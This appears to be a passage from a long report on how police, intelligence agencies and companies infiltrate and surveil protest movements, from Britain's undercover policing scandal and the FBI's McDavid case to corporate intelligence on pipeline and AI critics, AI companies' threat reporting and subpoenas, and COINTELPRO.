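Agencies were putting people inside movements long before group chats existed. Informants are members or associates of a group who report on it to the authorities, while undercover officers are police employees who join under a false identity. Both can learn things that a wiretap often misses, such as who is becoming discouraged or is short of money. They also influence the group, because anyone who spends years in a small group affects what it does.

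### How infiltration proceeds

Groups with open meetings are the easiest place for an infiltrator to start. The agency may care more about other groups, but members of an open group often know people in more secretive ones. After a year of attending public meetings, the infiltrator has friends who will vouch for him.

The FBI informant known as Anna started out in 2003 as a 17-year-old college student in Florida who wanted extra credit. She bought ratty clothes at a thrift shop and tried to join the planning meetings for a protest in Miami. The organizers suspected her and shut her out, but she came back the next day in a mask and got in. A classmate who worked in law enforcement passed her paper about it to his bosses, and the police and the FBI soon asked her to go undercover at other protests, according to The Intercept's *An FBI Informant Seduced Eric McDavid Into a Bomb Plot* (2015).

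Many British undercover officers took the name of a child who had died, so that anyone who checked would find a real birth certificate. But a suspicious activist could also look for a death certificate. Members of a left-wing group did so in 1976 and confronted an officer named Richard Clark with what they found. His managers knew about this, yet other officers kept using dead children's names for years.

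Next, the infiltrator makes himself useful. Campaign groups are usually short of people who will do dull jobs, and a volunteer with a van, free evenings and some cash soon becomes hard to replace. Driving is especially good cover because the driver learns where everyone lives and needs to know in advance where the group is going. Officers also took formal posts. A former manager told the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023), a public inquiry into undercover policing in England and Wales, that he and his colleagues encouraged officers to become branch treasurers or membership secretaries. Officers were supposed to avoid posts that involved "direction setting," but some took those too.

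They then usually report on nearly everything. The inquiry recovered about 2,600 reports that undercover officers wrote in the three years after April 1975. About 1,400 concerned individuals, including their views, jobs, relationships and family lives. Only 200, or one in thirteen, covered plans for events that might have affected public order. The true share was probably a little higher, because most of the surviving reports come from MI5's files, and the police kept some reports on demonstrations that MI5 did not. Former officers said it was up to the recipients to decide what was useful.

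Undercover officers have difficulty leaving a movement because people will miss a close friend who vanishes overnight. The officer John Dines deceived the activist Helen Steel into a two-year relationship. He pretended to have a breakdown before he disappeared, then wrote to her from abroad. She spent years trying to find him.

### Informants compared with officers

Undercover officers do the work because it is their job, but informants have more varied motives. Some want money, or help with a criminal charge or an immigration problem. Others hold a grudge, or believe their friends have become dangerous. The motive affects how far an agency should trust an informant's reports, since an informant paid for results earns more if the threat looks bigger.

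Officers are also easier to control, at least in theory. They have training, a rank and a pension to lose, and a manager can order them home. An informant has a private life that the agency doesn't control, and an agency that depends on him has a reason to protect him even from people he may have hurt. The former partner of an MI5 informant among neo-Nazis, known in court as Agent X, accused him of attacking her. Lawless (2026), in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*, reports that MI5 apologized and paid her compensation, and that a tribunal found it had repeatedly given "a false account" of its dealings over him.

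Informants are harder for a group to detect than undercover officers because their pasts are real, whereas an officer's invented past may have gaps. This probably matters for AI safety organizations, because few police officers could pass as machine learning researchers, while almost anyone could volunteer for a protest group. An agency that wanted a source inside an organization that evaluates AI models would find it easier to recruit someone who already worked there.

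### The Special Demonstration Squad

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad in July 1968 to learn what opponents of the Vietnam War were planning for a march that October. The operation succeeded, and the squad continued for forty years. A second unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, did similar work from about 1999 to 2010. According to press reports, about 139 undercover officers spied on more than 1,000 groups, mostly on the left.

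The squad's main purposes were to help uniformed police prepare for demonstrations and to collect information on people and groups that MI5 considered subversive. These included law-abiding organizations whose long-term aims seemed to threaten the democratic order. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, approved and funded the squad each year. According to the inquiry, neither Home Office officials nor senior police officers appear to have asked whether police should be entering people's homes under false names.

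Many male officers had sexual relationships with women who did not know they were police. Donna McLean, who gave evidence to the inquiry in February 2026, lived with one for two years (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, *UCPI Daily Reports*). The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report from 2014 or 2015 that listed 24 allegations against 19 officers. The report acknowledged that officers had done this to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification." The police also knew that some of the women were unaware of the deception, but chose not to tell them.

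The inquiry has since identified seven more officers, and a campaign group that represents the women counts at least 60 of them. Any such count is likely to be too low. One officer denied a relationship when police investigators asked in 2013, and again in a statement to the inquiry in 2022. He admitted it in July 2026, after a member of the public who had watched Steel testify came forward with information.

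### Mark Kennedy and the power station

Mark Kennedy, an officer in the second unit, spent seven years posing as an environmental activist called Mark Stone. In 2009 he joined a plan to occupy the coal-fired power station at Ratcliffe-on-Soar, near Nottingham, for a week. One team would lock themselves to the coal conveyors, and another would climb the chimney and occupy the flue. The activists had hired ten vehicles and collected food, climbing gear and walkie-talkies. The police had good reason to want advance knowledge of the plan, because it was illegal and someone could easily have fallen.

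According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Barkshire & Ors, R. v* (2011), Kennedy went on the first reconnaissance trip and on later ones, took part in briefings, checked the area for police and agreed to join the climbers. The judges called him "arguably, an agent provocateur," meaning an agent who encourages people to commit crimes, but nothing in their judgment suggests that the plan was his idea.

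Just after midnight on April 13, police arrested 114 people, including Kennedy, at a school where the activists had gathered. Prosecutors charged 26 of them with conspiracy to commit aggravated trespass, a minor offense. Twenty admitted the plan but argued that they had to act because carbon emissions threatened people's lives. The other six said they had not decided whether to take part.

Kennedy had secretly recorded the briefings at the school. At the trial of the 20, prosecutors told the jury that the activists mainly wanted publicity. But on the recording, speakers stressed that closing the station for seven days would greatly reduce emissions, which supported the 20's case. They also told people that they didn't have to get involved, which supported the six. The defense did not know the recording existed. In December 2010 the jury convicted all 20.

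Sir Christopher Rose, a retired appeal judge, investigated why the defense had not received the recording. Rose (2011), in *Ratcliffe-on-Soar Power Station Protest Inquiry into Disclosure*, found that the police had held it since 2009, along with transcripts and a statement signed by Kennedy. Senior officers' first objective had been "to protect the source." The officer in charge of disclosure had never dealt with an undercover officer's material, and his colleagues did not properly pass him the transcript. According to the Law Gazette, the prosecution's lawyer knew that an undercover officer was involved but relied too heavily on what the police told him. Rose blamed individuals and did not think the failings were systemic, which would mean that secrecy and carelessness were enough to convict 20 people unfairly.

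The Court of Appeal thought Kennedy had gone much further than his authorization allowed. But Rose saw the paperwork from November 2008 onward, and it had permitted Kennedy to participate in criminal damage, obstruction and aggravated trespass throughout. His superiors had apparently approved more than the judges realized, which makes him look less like a rogue.

The truth came out because Kennedy's partner discovered in 2010 that he was a police officer with two children (The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*). On January 5, 2011, a police officer gave a box containing some of the material to prosecutors, who dropped the case against the six two days later. The Court of Appeal quashed the other 20 convictions that July. After the arrests, Kennedy had stayed among the activists and told his handler how they were reacting. The activists were discussing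 the case through a shared email address, and the judges could not establish whether Kennedy had passed on confidential legal advice.

The police inspectorate's *Review of the National Public Order Intelligence Unit* found that the unit's operations were riskier than undercover work against serious criminals and less well controlled. Kate Wilson, one of the women deceived by Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer in the unit, later won a case against the police. But the public inquiry into undercover policing has not yet held hearings on the unit and may never do so.

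The Undercover Policing Inquiry opened in 2015 and expected to finish in about three years. It has cost £145 million, and it heard its last open evidence on the first squad only in September 2026. Its chair, Sir John Mitting, retires in 2027. In July 2026 the Home Office began a consultation on the remaining parts, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026). According to the Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear 'spy cops' inquiry may be shut down*, the Home Office suggested that other approaches might bring accountability and reform within a more reasonable time. Its three alternatives were a narrower inquiry, a review without legal powers, and voluntary disclosure by the police to victims. The Home Office has a point about the delay, but voluntary disclosure would rely on the police to disclose what they decided a decade ago to keep from women.

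Campaigners blame the police for the delays. They gathered 2,690 letters to the Home Office, all against cutting the inquiry short (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry*, 2026), though the unanimity is unsurprising because they had asked their supporters to write. Their stronger objection is that the minister overseeing the consultation, Lord Hanson, has a conflict of interest because he was policing minister in 2009, when Kennedy was deceiving a woman known as Lisa into a six-year relationship.

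### Eric McDavid and the FBI's cabin

The Ratcliffe activists would probably have gone ahead without Kennedy, but it is much less clear that Eric McDavid would have tried to make a bomb without Anna.

McDavid, a 26-year-old Californian, met Anna at an anarchist gathering in Iowa in 2004. The FBI became interested in him in February 2005, when it arrested a friend of his for planting five incendiary devices near Sacramento. The arrest was a good reason to ask about McDavid. In June 2005 Anna wrote to him, "I think you and I could be great," and he answered that he missed her. She later told the FBI that he had talked about making small bombs. Nobody recorded that conversation, and he denies it.

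By autumn McDavid had gone home and lost touch with Anna. The FBI sent her to California with a story about a sick aunt and paid for another young activist to fly out. In January 2006 it rented a car and a cabin in the woods and wired both for recording. Its bomb technicians wrote a recipe that looked real but would not produce a working explosive. McDavid was in love with Anna, and the FBI's behavioral experts, who had read some of his messages, advised her to put him off without rejecting him by saying, "We need to put the mission first. There's time for romance later."

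The recordings show Anna pressing for a plan while the others smoke marijuana and talk about Star Wars. "I don't like this amorphous crap," she told them. But the group also scouted a dam and a forest genetics laboratory, bought supplies and tried to cook the recipe, stopping when the bowl cracked. Agents arrested McDavid and his two friends the next day. The friends testified against him, a jury convicted him in 2007, and the judge sentenced him to nearly 20 years. The FBI paid Anna about $65,000 for her undercover work.

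McDavid's defense was entrapment. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.2 Entrapment*, the model jury instruction for federal courts on the West Coast, prosecutors can defeat this defense by proving either that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime before government agents contacted him or that the agents did not induce him to commit it. A predisposed defendant therefore loses the defense even if agents pressured him heavily. To judge predisposition, jurors consider whether he was reluctant, what his character was like, who first suggested the crime, whether he did it for profit, and what the agents did to persuade him.

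The jurors asked whether Anna had been a government agent in August 2004. The judge correctly told them yes, but the typed answer they later received was no. In *United States of America v. Eric McDavid* (2010), the Ninth Circuit decided that the mistake made no difference because McDavid was clearly predisposed to commit the crime. Anna and his friends had testified that the bombing campaign was his idea, and he had shown no reluctance. The judges added that his strong ideology was arguably better evidence of predisposition than a profit motive would have been. This reasoning should worry any movement whose members hold strong beliefs, because an informant's target may have his sincerity used against him.

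The appeal judges did not know that the government had failed to hand over about 2,500 pages. These included McDavid's messages to Anna and a request to give her a polygraph test, which her FBI handler had blocked. His supporters obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. In January 2015 McDavid pleaded guilty to a lesser charge that carried at most five years, and was freed after serving almost nine years. The Associated Press article *Convicted 'eco-terrorist' freed amid evidence dispute* quotes a prosecutor who called the failure a mistake and still thought McDavid guilty. Prosecutors later said only 11 of the withheld documents should have gone to the defense.

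McDavid was not entirely innocent, since he boiled chemicals that he thought would make a bomb. But the FBI supplied the recipe, the cabin and the car, and pushed the plot forward more than he did. Its informant was also the only source for what he had said at the beginning. A jury that had seen his letters might still have convicted him, but it would have understood much better why he was at the cabin.

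Informants sometimes push people toward crime. In 1974, Gary Marx wrote about 34 American cases and judged that in about two-thirds of them the agent had gone beyond gathering information to active provocation. His cases came largely from press reports and trials, where an informant who only gathered information would rarely appear, so the share among all informants must be lower. Marx argues convincingly that infiltrators provoke because they need to prove their loyalty to the group and their value to their handlers, and proposing something illegal can do both.

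Under English law, by contrast, a judge can stop a trial if the state created the crime, but entrapment is not a defense that the jury can consider. The Court of Appeal said the Ratcliffe defendants had been unable to argue entrapment because the prosecution had not disclosed its material on Kennedy's role.

### Plans that nobody outside can see

Some people discuss violence only with friends they trust. In July 2017 Jack Renshaw, a British neo-Nazi, told a few companions in a pub that he was going to kill his local member of Parliament, Rosie Cooper. He had already bought a machete. Police were investigating him for other crimes but knew nothing about this plan. One of the men at the table, Robbie Mullen, had turned against their group and was secretly informing for Hope not Hate, an anti-fascist campaign group, which raised the alarm. Renshaw pleaded guilty to preparing to murder Cooper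 and received a life sentence.

Mullen very likely saved Cooper's life, and it is hard to see how an outsider could have. The machete and the guilty plea also make it unlikely that he invented or encouraged the plot. But Mullen had joined the group as a believer and reported on it because he lost that belief. His case is a good argument for making it easy for insiders to come forward, and for infiltrating groups that already praise murder. It is a much weaker argument for sending officers into peaceful campaigns for years.

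The squad's defenders mainly cited a different benefit, keeping order at demonstrations. Mitting accepted in his 2023 report that its officers had made a real contribution. He examined 13 events between 1975 and 1980 that police had handled well because of advance intelligence, and found evidence of the squad's reporting for only six. Before a violent clash in Lewisham in 1977, the far-right National Front had told the police its route, and its opponents were certain to turn up. So the police would have sent a large force even without the squad's reports, which mostly helped them decide where to put it.

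Mitting thought that police could justify long-term infiltration if it was meant to stop serious crime, including terrorism, or, by the standards of the time, to deal with a group that posed a real threat to the state. He found that only three of the groups the squad infiltrated between 1968 and 1982 met either test. One was Provisional Sinn Fein, the political wing of the IRA, and he named the other two only in a secret report. He concluded that the end did not justify the means for the rest, and that the squad would have been closed quickly if the public had known what it was doing. He also believed that most of the officers had acted conscientiously.

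Nobody can know in advance which groups will turn out to be dangerous, so police could justify a short look at a group that had given some cause for concern. That doesn't explain why officers stayed for years in groups where they had found nothing. HMIC took a similar position on Kennedy's unit. It defended undercover work that protects the public from serious harm, but only where that work is necessary and proportionate.

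### What infiltration does to a group

In 2008 the sociologist Amory Starr and four colleagues published a study of 71 American social justice organizations, based on interviews with their members. Activists described people dropping out and other groups keeping their distance. Some organizers had stopped taking notes or keeping lists, and spent time on security that they would once have spent on recruiting. Members were suspicious of newcomers, which is a serious problem because a movement can't grow without them.

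The study had no comparison group of similar organizations that the authorities had left alone. Its subjects were recalling a period when many American protest movements shrank for other reasons, including the public mood after September 11. It also could not separate the effects of infiltrators from those of other surveillance. It is therefore better evidence of how activists respond to surveillance than of how many members a group will lose.

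Fear of infiltrators can damage a group even when there are none, which is why the FBI sometimes planted false accusations against loyal members. A group that has just discovered a real infiltrator may also misjudge what to look for. Kennedy was helpful, experienced and generous with his time, as the best volunteers are. If PauseAI or a similar group began to distrust everyone who offered to drive, it would mostly lose honest people, while a trained officer with a good story would probably still be accepted.

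## What companies contribute to surveillance of their critics

Like police forces, companies plant people in campaign groups, using hired investigators. Some also watch protests, read their critics' posts and keep lists of people who worry them. A company and an agency interested in the same people have good reason to cooperate, because each has things the other lacks.

A company has money, and it has people on the site every day. It can pay a contractor to follow a campaign for months, which few county sheriffs could afford, and its guards will notice an unfamiliar car at the gate. A police agency has criminal records, informants, reports from other regions, and the power to search and arrest people. In a typical exchange, the company gives the police its site reports and perhaps helps with their costs, and the police share intelligence and respond quickly when there is trouble.

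Much of this information sharing is sensible. A pipeline operator should hear about a plan to blow up its pipeline, and the police should hear about a man cutting the fence. But the Constitution's limits on searches and the FBI's guidelines bind the government, and generally not a company acting on its own initiative. An agency may therefore receive a file on a peaceful activist that it would have had difficulty compiling under its own rules.

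### How information and money change hands

The most formal channels are programs for the 16 sectors that the US government recognizes as critical infrastructure. Through one such program, InfraGard, the FBI vets people who work in these sectors and sends them unpublished threat information. Under a 2002 law, the public can't use freedom of information requests to get security information that companies volunteer to the government about critical infrastructure. The law encourages companies to disclose their weaknesses, but it could also stop an activist from finding out what a company told the government about her.

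Fusion centers also send out bulletins. Before the Philadelphia warning about data centers, Sledge and Biddle report, fusion centers had warned about opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines.

Canada's natural resources ministry held classified briefings where police and intelligence officers spoke to energy companies. The pipeline company Enbridge sponsored the breakfast, lunch and coffee at one of these events, according to documents that The Guardian reported on in 2013. The sponsorship probably gained Enbridge nothing, but opponents of its pipelines had no similar chance to talk to the officers.

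Companies and government agencies also share information through personal ties. Corporate security departments like to hire retired police and intelligence officers, who know the work and can phone their former colleagues. A phone call leaves much less of a record than a bulletin, so outsiders rarely learn how much information passes this way.

### Sizewell and Greenpeace France

In January 1983, a public inquiry opened into plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on the English coast. Two years later, the British press reported that private investigators had been gathering information on the objectors. Zeus Security Consultants had taken the job and passed it to a smaller agency, which brought in another investigator. The suspected clients were the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned body that wanted to build the reactor, and the security services, but nobody has proved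 who ordered the work. The investigators themselves may not have known, because the job went through three layers of contractors.

In March 1984 someone abducted and killed Hilda Murrell, a 78-year-old rose grower who was preparing a paper for the same inquiry. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, claimed that British intelligence was involved. In 2005 a jury convicted Andrew George, a laborer who was 16 at the time of the murder, largely on DNA evidence. Some of Murrell's family and friends still doubt the official account, but no court has found that the state played any part in her death.

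The French case produced better evidence because it went to trial. In 2006 a small firm called Kargus Consultants hacked the computer of Yannick Jadot, then campaigns director of Greenpeace France, and took about 1,400 documents. The head of Kargus had worked for French foreign intelligence. His firm had a contract with EDF, the state-controlled utility that runs France's nuclear plants. In November 2011 a court in Nanterre convicted EDF, two of its security officials and the hackers. It fined EDF €1.5 million and awarded Greenpeace €500,000 in damages.

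EDF said it had paid only for lawful monitoring and knew nothing about any hacking. In February 2013 an appeal court acquitted the company and the more senior of the two officials, a retired admiral, but upheld his subordinate's conviction. The courts therefore found that Kargus hacked Greenpeace and that someone at EDF was complicit, but did not find the company responsible. A client that hires a contractor for "monitoring" without asking about its methods can benefit from a crime while avoiding much of the legal risk.

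### Pipelines in North Dakota and Minnesota

In 2016 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to stop Energy Transfer from finishing the Dakota Access oil pipeline. That September, after private guards' dogs bit protesters, the company brought in TigerSwan, a security firm whose founder had served in the Army's Delta Force. The next year, The Intercept obtained more than 100 of TigerSwan's internal documents, one of which called the protests "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component." The documents also describe aerial surveillance, monitoring of social media, attempts to infiltrate the camps, and regular reports that TigerSwan shared with the police.

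Energy Transfer needed protection. Two women later admitted setting fire to construction equipment in Iowa and burning through the pipeline's valves with torches. Most people in the camps did nothing like this, but a contractor who thinks he is fighting an insurgency will treat all of them as possible insurgents. He also has a financial incentive to see the threat as ongoing, because he is paid for as long as it lasts.

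The documents are good evidence of what TigerSwan reported and to whom, though a contractor may exaggerate its achievements to impress a client. No court has ruled on TigerSwan's conduct in the camps. North Dakota's licensing board sued the firm in 2017 for working without a security licence, and TigerSwan responded that it had only provided consulting. It settled in 2020 for $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

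After the protests, Energy Transfer gave North Dakota $15 million toward the cost of policing them, which was about $38 million. When Minnesota's Public Utilities Commission approved Enbridge's Line 3 pipeline, it required the company to fund an account from which police could claim the costs of dealing with protests. Enbridge paid about $8.6 million to police and other public agencies, according to Grist, an environmental news outlet. Officers made hundreds of arrests during construction.

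The commission had a good reason for this arrangement, because poor rural counties should not have to pay for a company's controversial project. An independent manager reviewed the claims, so Enbridge didn't choose which ones to pay. Opponents alleged that the money had turned the police into the company's private guards. The payments are documented, but they can't show whether the money changed how officers behaved, since police would have arrested people for blocking the site even without it.

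Reimbursement still creates a bad incentive. Suppose the sheriff would normally send five patrols a week. If a company repays every claim, extra patrols cost the county nothing, so the sheriff has no financial reason to stop at five. A fixed payment that the state set before construction would protect taxpayers without rewarding extra policing.

### Two reports that mixed protest with terrorism

In January 2014 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) completed an intelligence assessment of criminal threats to the petroleum industry. The assessment, which leaked to the press a year later, described a "growing, highly organized and well-financed anti-Canada petroleum movement" made up of peaceful activists, militants and violent extremists. "Anti-Canada petroleum" probably meant opposed to Canadian petroleum, but many readers took it to mean opposed to Canada.

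The officers had real crimes to consider, including six explosions on gas pipelines in British Columbia in 2008 and 2009 that the police never solved. Yet, like the American analysts who wrote about "anti-technology extremists," they treated peaceful and violent people as parts of one movement. The assessment doesn't show what, if anything, the officers did as a result. Campaigners suspected that the state was spying on pipeline opponents for the industry's benefit. A watchdog later dismissed a complaint that Canada's intelligence service had spied on them unlawfully, although it found that the service had picked up some information on peaceful groups during other investigations.

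The facts of the Pennsylvania case are much less disputed. In 2010 the state's homeland security office was paying a private firm, the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response, roughly $100,000 for regular bulletins on possible threats. The bulletins listed public meetings about gas drilling and a screening of *Gasland*, a documentary critical of the industry. The office's director, James Powers, made sure drilling companies got them too. He explained in an email, sent by mistake to an opponent of drilling, that he wanted to support the companies while "not feeding those groups fomenting dissent" against them.

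Governor Rendell apologized and said he had not known about the bulletins, and Powers soon resigned. It is less clear whether any police officer acted on them. But the email shows that a public official was using a counterterrorism budget to help one side of a political dispute.

### The firms that sell reports on AI's critics

Contractors now sell intelligence on opposition to AI. SITE Intelligence Group and similar firms have long sold reports on jihadists and neo-Nazis, many of whom openly want violence. The newer products cover a much wider range of people. According to *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw 2026), the monitoring company Liferaft analyzed thousands of posts for one of them, expressing, for example, "anger at AI executives" and "opposition to new data centers." Kroll, a large corporate investigation firm, advertises intelligence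 on "activism" and "labor tensions" to data center operators.

In March 2025 a third firm, RANE, emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sales between states, to offer a report on rising hostility to the technology sector. Its topics included "misinformation and conspiracy theories" and how companies could reduce the risk from this hostility. In a webinar in May 2026, RANE's analysts listed protests by artists, trade unions and laid-off workers, and warned that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of turning to violent extremism. RANE also owns Stratfor, an intelligence firm whose leaked emails showed it had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola.

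Most of the products Boguslaw describes mainly cover public opinion and trends, so "dossiers" is too strong a word for them, and he doesn't show that the commission bought anything. But these firms, like the Pennsylvania contractor, have an incentive to report threats, because clients have more reason to renew a subscription if the reports give them something to worry about. Liferaft, for example, warned of frustration becoming "coordinated rhetoric," a phrase that also fairly describes any advocacy campaign.

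### The proposal to make AI critical infrastructure

The case for designating AI as critical infrastructure rests mostly on threats from foreign states and hackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) points out that many systems depend on models built by a few companies, so a flaw in one model could spread widely. Attackers could corrupt a model's training data or steal its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They could also hit the large electrical transformers that supply data centers, which often have little protection and can take months or years to replace. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

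A company can guard its own buildings but not the power grid. No federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centers, a gap that American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also criticizes. A designation would put one agency in charge of the sector's risks and require companies to report serious cyber incidents. The intelligence agencies would assess threats to AI and share what the law allows with the industry. CyberScoop reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps companies defend against hackers.

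Boguslaw fears that designation would bring more surveillance of AI's critics, and he presents the campaign for it as the industry's own. That is misleading, because the campaign includes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies for AI safeguards. But the group's report doesn't discuss protesters, and the group doesn't propose any safeguard to keep lawful protest out of the threat assessments, so his worry remains unanswered.

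Police can already monitor AI's critics without a designation, as they did in Philadelphia. A designation would add an office whose job is to look for threats to AI, and companies would have a standing invitation to report possible threats to it. Judging by the energy cases, such an office could plausibly pass on a contractor's report about angry posts. But much of its work would concern hacking and power supplies, and the country probably needs someone to do that work. The president could reduce the risk by barring the office from collecting or sharing information on people who have neither threatened nor committed a crime.

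The designation could also divide AI safety organizations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition of the AI sector includes "evaluation and alignment systems" that AI companies "and other research organizations" develop. A safety organization that evaluates models might therefore count as part of the protected industry and receive its intelligence briefings, and those briefings might cover safety groups that protest outside data centers.

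State law is a separate risk. Since 2017, several states have raised the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure, mostly with pipelines in mind. In Oklahoma, an organization that conspires with a trespasser can face a fine ten times the individual's. A federal designation would give legislators an easy argument for adding data centers to the lists of sites in these laws, though it would not change the lists itself.

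### What Anthropic monitors

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to track activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He drew on a podcast with two of the company's security managers, a job posting and other journalists' work. He called the company's approach "pre-crime," a term Anthropic does not appear to have used. Anthropic didn't respond to his request for comment, but *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a Turkish account of the story, reports that the company denies the claims.

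On the podcast, one of the managers said the risk detection firm Samdesk had warned Anthropic that a protest was starting earlier than planned. With about an hour's notice, Anthropic rerouted a visiting executive to a hotel's service entrance. Any company would want such a warning, and nothing in the story suggests that Anthropic tried to identify the protesters.

The job posting is more troubling. Anthropic wanted someone to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats," and listed activism among them, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. Activism is not a threat in itself. The company may have meant only activists who break into offices, but the posting did not limit the term to them.

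Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it follows concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to the police.

Anthropic has real reasons to worry. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* describes a man who slipped into the company's lobby behind an employee in April 2026, five days after the attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home. He told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The guard had no quick way to tell whether he was dangerous or only frightened.

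Anthropic also reports some of its users to the police. In one case a man told Claude that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights." He later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. The company refused to show the San Francisco police the messages, citing internal policy. This partly protected the man's privacy but made it harder for officers to judge whether he was serious.

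Anthropic gave the FBI a user's messages and personal data after a threat to its headquarters. South Korean police then visited the man and found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. Anthropic has also reported threats against others. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how deputies arrested a Florida woman after Anthropic reported that she had threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office.

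The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), from a local news site, counts at least nine police reports that Anthropic made that year about threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned Claude chats, and in some of those cases the company's own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. Nine reports is few for a product with millions of users, so the company is clearly not reporting everyone who writes something angry about it.

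Still, its incentives favor reporting too much. A company that considers only its own interests will report a threat whenever:

chance that the threat is real × harm if it is real > cost to the company of reporting it

Suppose an attack would do $10 million of harm and a report takes $200 of staff time. The company will then report any threat with at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of being real. But a police visit also takes up officers' time and frightens the user. If these harms add up to $2,000, a report is worth making only when the chance is above about 1 in 4,500. The company would report threats up to eleven times less likely than that, because other people bear most of the cost of a mistake. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes a legal expert who expects the pressure to "over-disclose" to grow as AI companies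 become more hated.

All these referrals concerned apparent threats of violence, not mere criticism of AI. No one has shown that an AI company searched its customers' chats for political opponents. But an AI company could do this, unlike a pipeline company, because an AI safety group that drafts its campaign plans with the company's chatbot is putting them on the company's servers.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

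In 2025 OpenAI sought information about its critics through the courts. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. As part of its defense, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticized the change.

One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, a small organization that had co-sponsored SB 53, a California AI safety bill. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI asked about any links to Elon Musk and requested Encode's communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

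Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that October. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and said it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. He added that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that deputies often deliver them.

He had a point about Encode, since a group that enters a lawsuit can expect questions about its interest in the case. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages about a state bill. The request to the Midas Project was harder to defend, because the group had taken no part in the lawsuit. Both groups said Musk did not fund them. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics and refused to hand over the documents.

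One of the recipients, the Future of Life Institute, had received money from Musk years earlier. But as with the accusations about China, a shared aim and an old donation don't prove that he controlled it. Even some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great," and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

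No intelligence agency took part, and the recipients knew who wanted their records and could object. In those respects, a subpoena is much better than an infiltrator. But the legal work was expensive for groups with few staff, and Johnston said insurers refused to cover his group afterwards. A company can therefore harm a critic with a subpoena even if it gets no documents.

### When protection becomes political intelligence

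Companies have a duty to protect their staff, which requires some monitoring. A security manager needs to know when a protest will start, how many people are likely to come and whether anyone has threatened violence, but not who funds the organizers or which senators they are meeting. The company's records usually show which kind of information it was collecting.

| Question | Ordinary protection | Political intelligence |
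|---|---|---|
| What starts a file on someone? | A threat, a break-in or repeated harassment | Criticism, leadership of a campaign or attendance at a lawful protest |
| What goes into it? | Messages, movements near staff or sites, access to weapons | Donors, strategy, allies, contacts with journalists and officials |
| How does the company get it? | Public posts, guards' reports, the threat itself | Infiltrators, hacking, or a lawsuit about something else |
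| Who sees it? | Security staff, and the police if someone may be in danger | Lobbyists, public relations staff, friendly officials |
| When does it end? | When the danger has passed | When the campaign has lost |

The fourth question is probably the most useful, because a guard's report on a protest can be proper until someone forwards it to the department fighting the protesters' bill. TigerSwan fails on several of these questions because it tried to infiltrate the camps and treated a whole movement as the enemy, while Powers fails on the fourth because of his own email.

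What is known about Anthropic fits the middle column better, apart from the word "activism" in its job posting. But the public doesn't know how many people are on its list, why they are on it or whether anyone outside the security team can read it. Anthropic could answer these questions without naming anyone or helping an attacker. Whenever it reports a user to the police, it could also tell them how credible its staff think the threat is.

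## How COINTELPRO and later programs disrupted movements

The FBI designed its COINTELPRO programs to weaken movements, whereas surveillance usually does so only as a side effect. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), for which staff read more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned many of the agents involved.

FBI agents took COINTELPRO's methods from the fight against foreign spies. The FBI saw the American Communist Party as an arm of Soviet intelligence, and had some reason to, since it had evidence that the party was involved in espionage until the late 1940s. In August 1956, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved a program to disrupt the party from within. Agents later attributed the decision to Supreme Court rulings that made Communists hard to prosecute, although the most important ruling came a year after the program began. The FBI went on to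 start four more programs.

| Program | Years | Whom it reached beyond its name |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1956–71 | Civil rights leaders whom the FBI thought insufficiently anti-Communist |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Outsiders who sponsored antiwar marches with the party |
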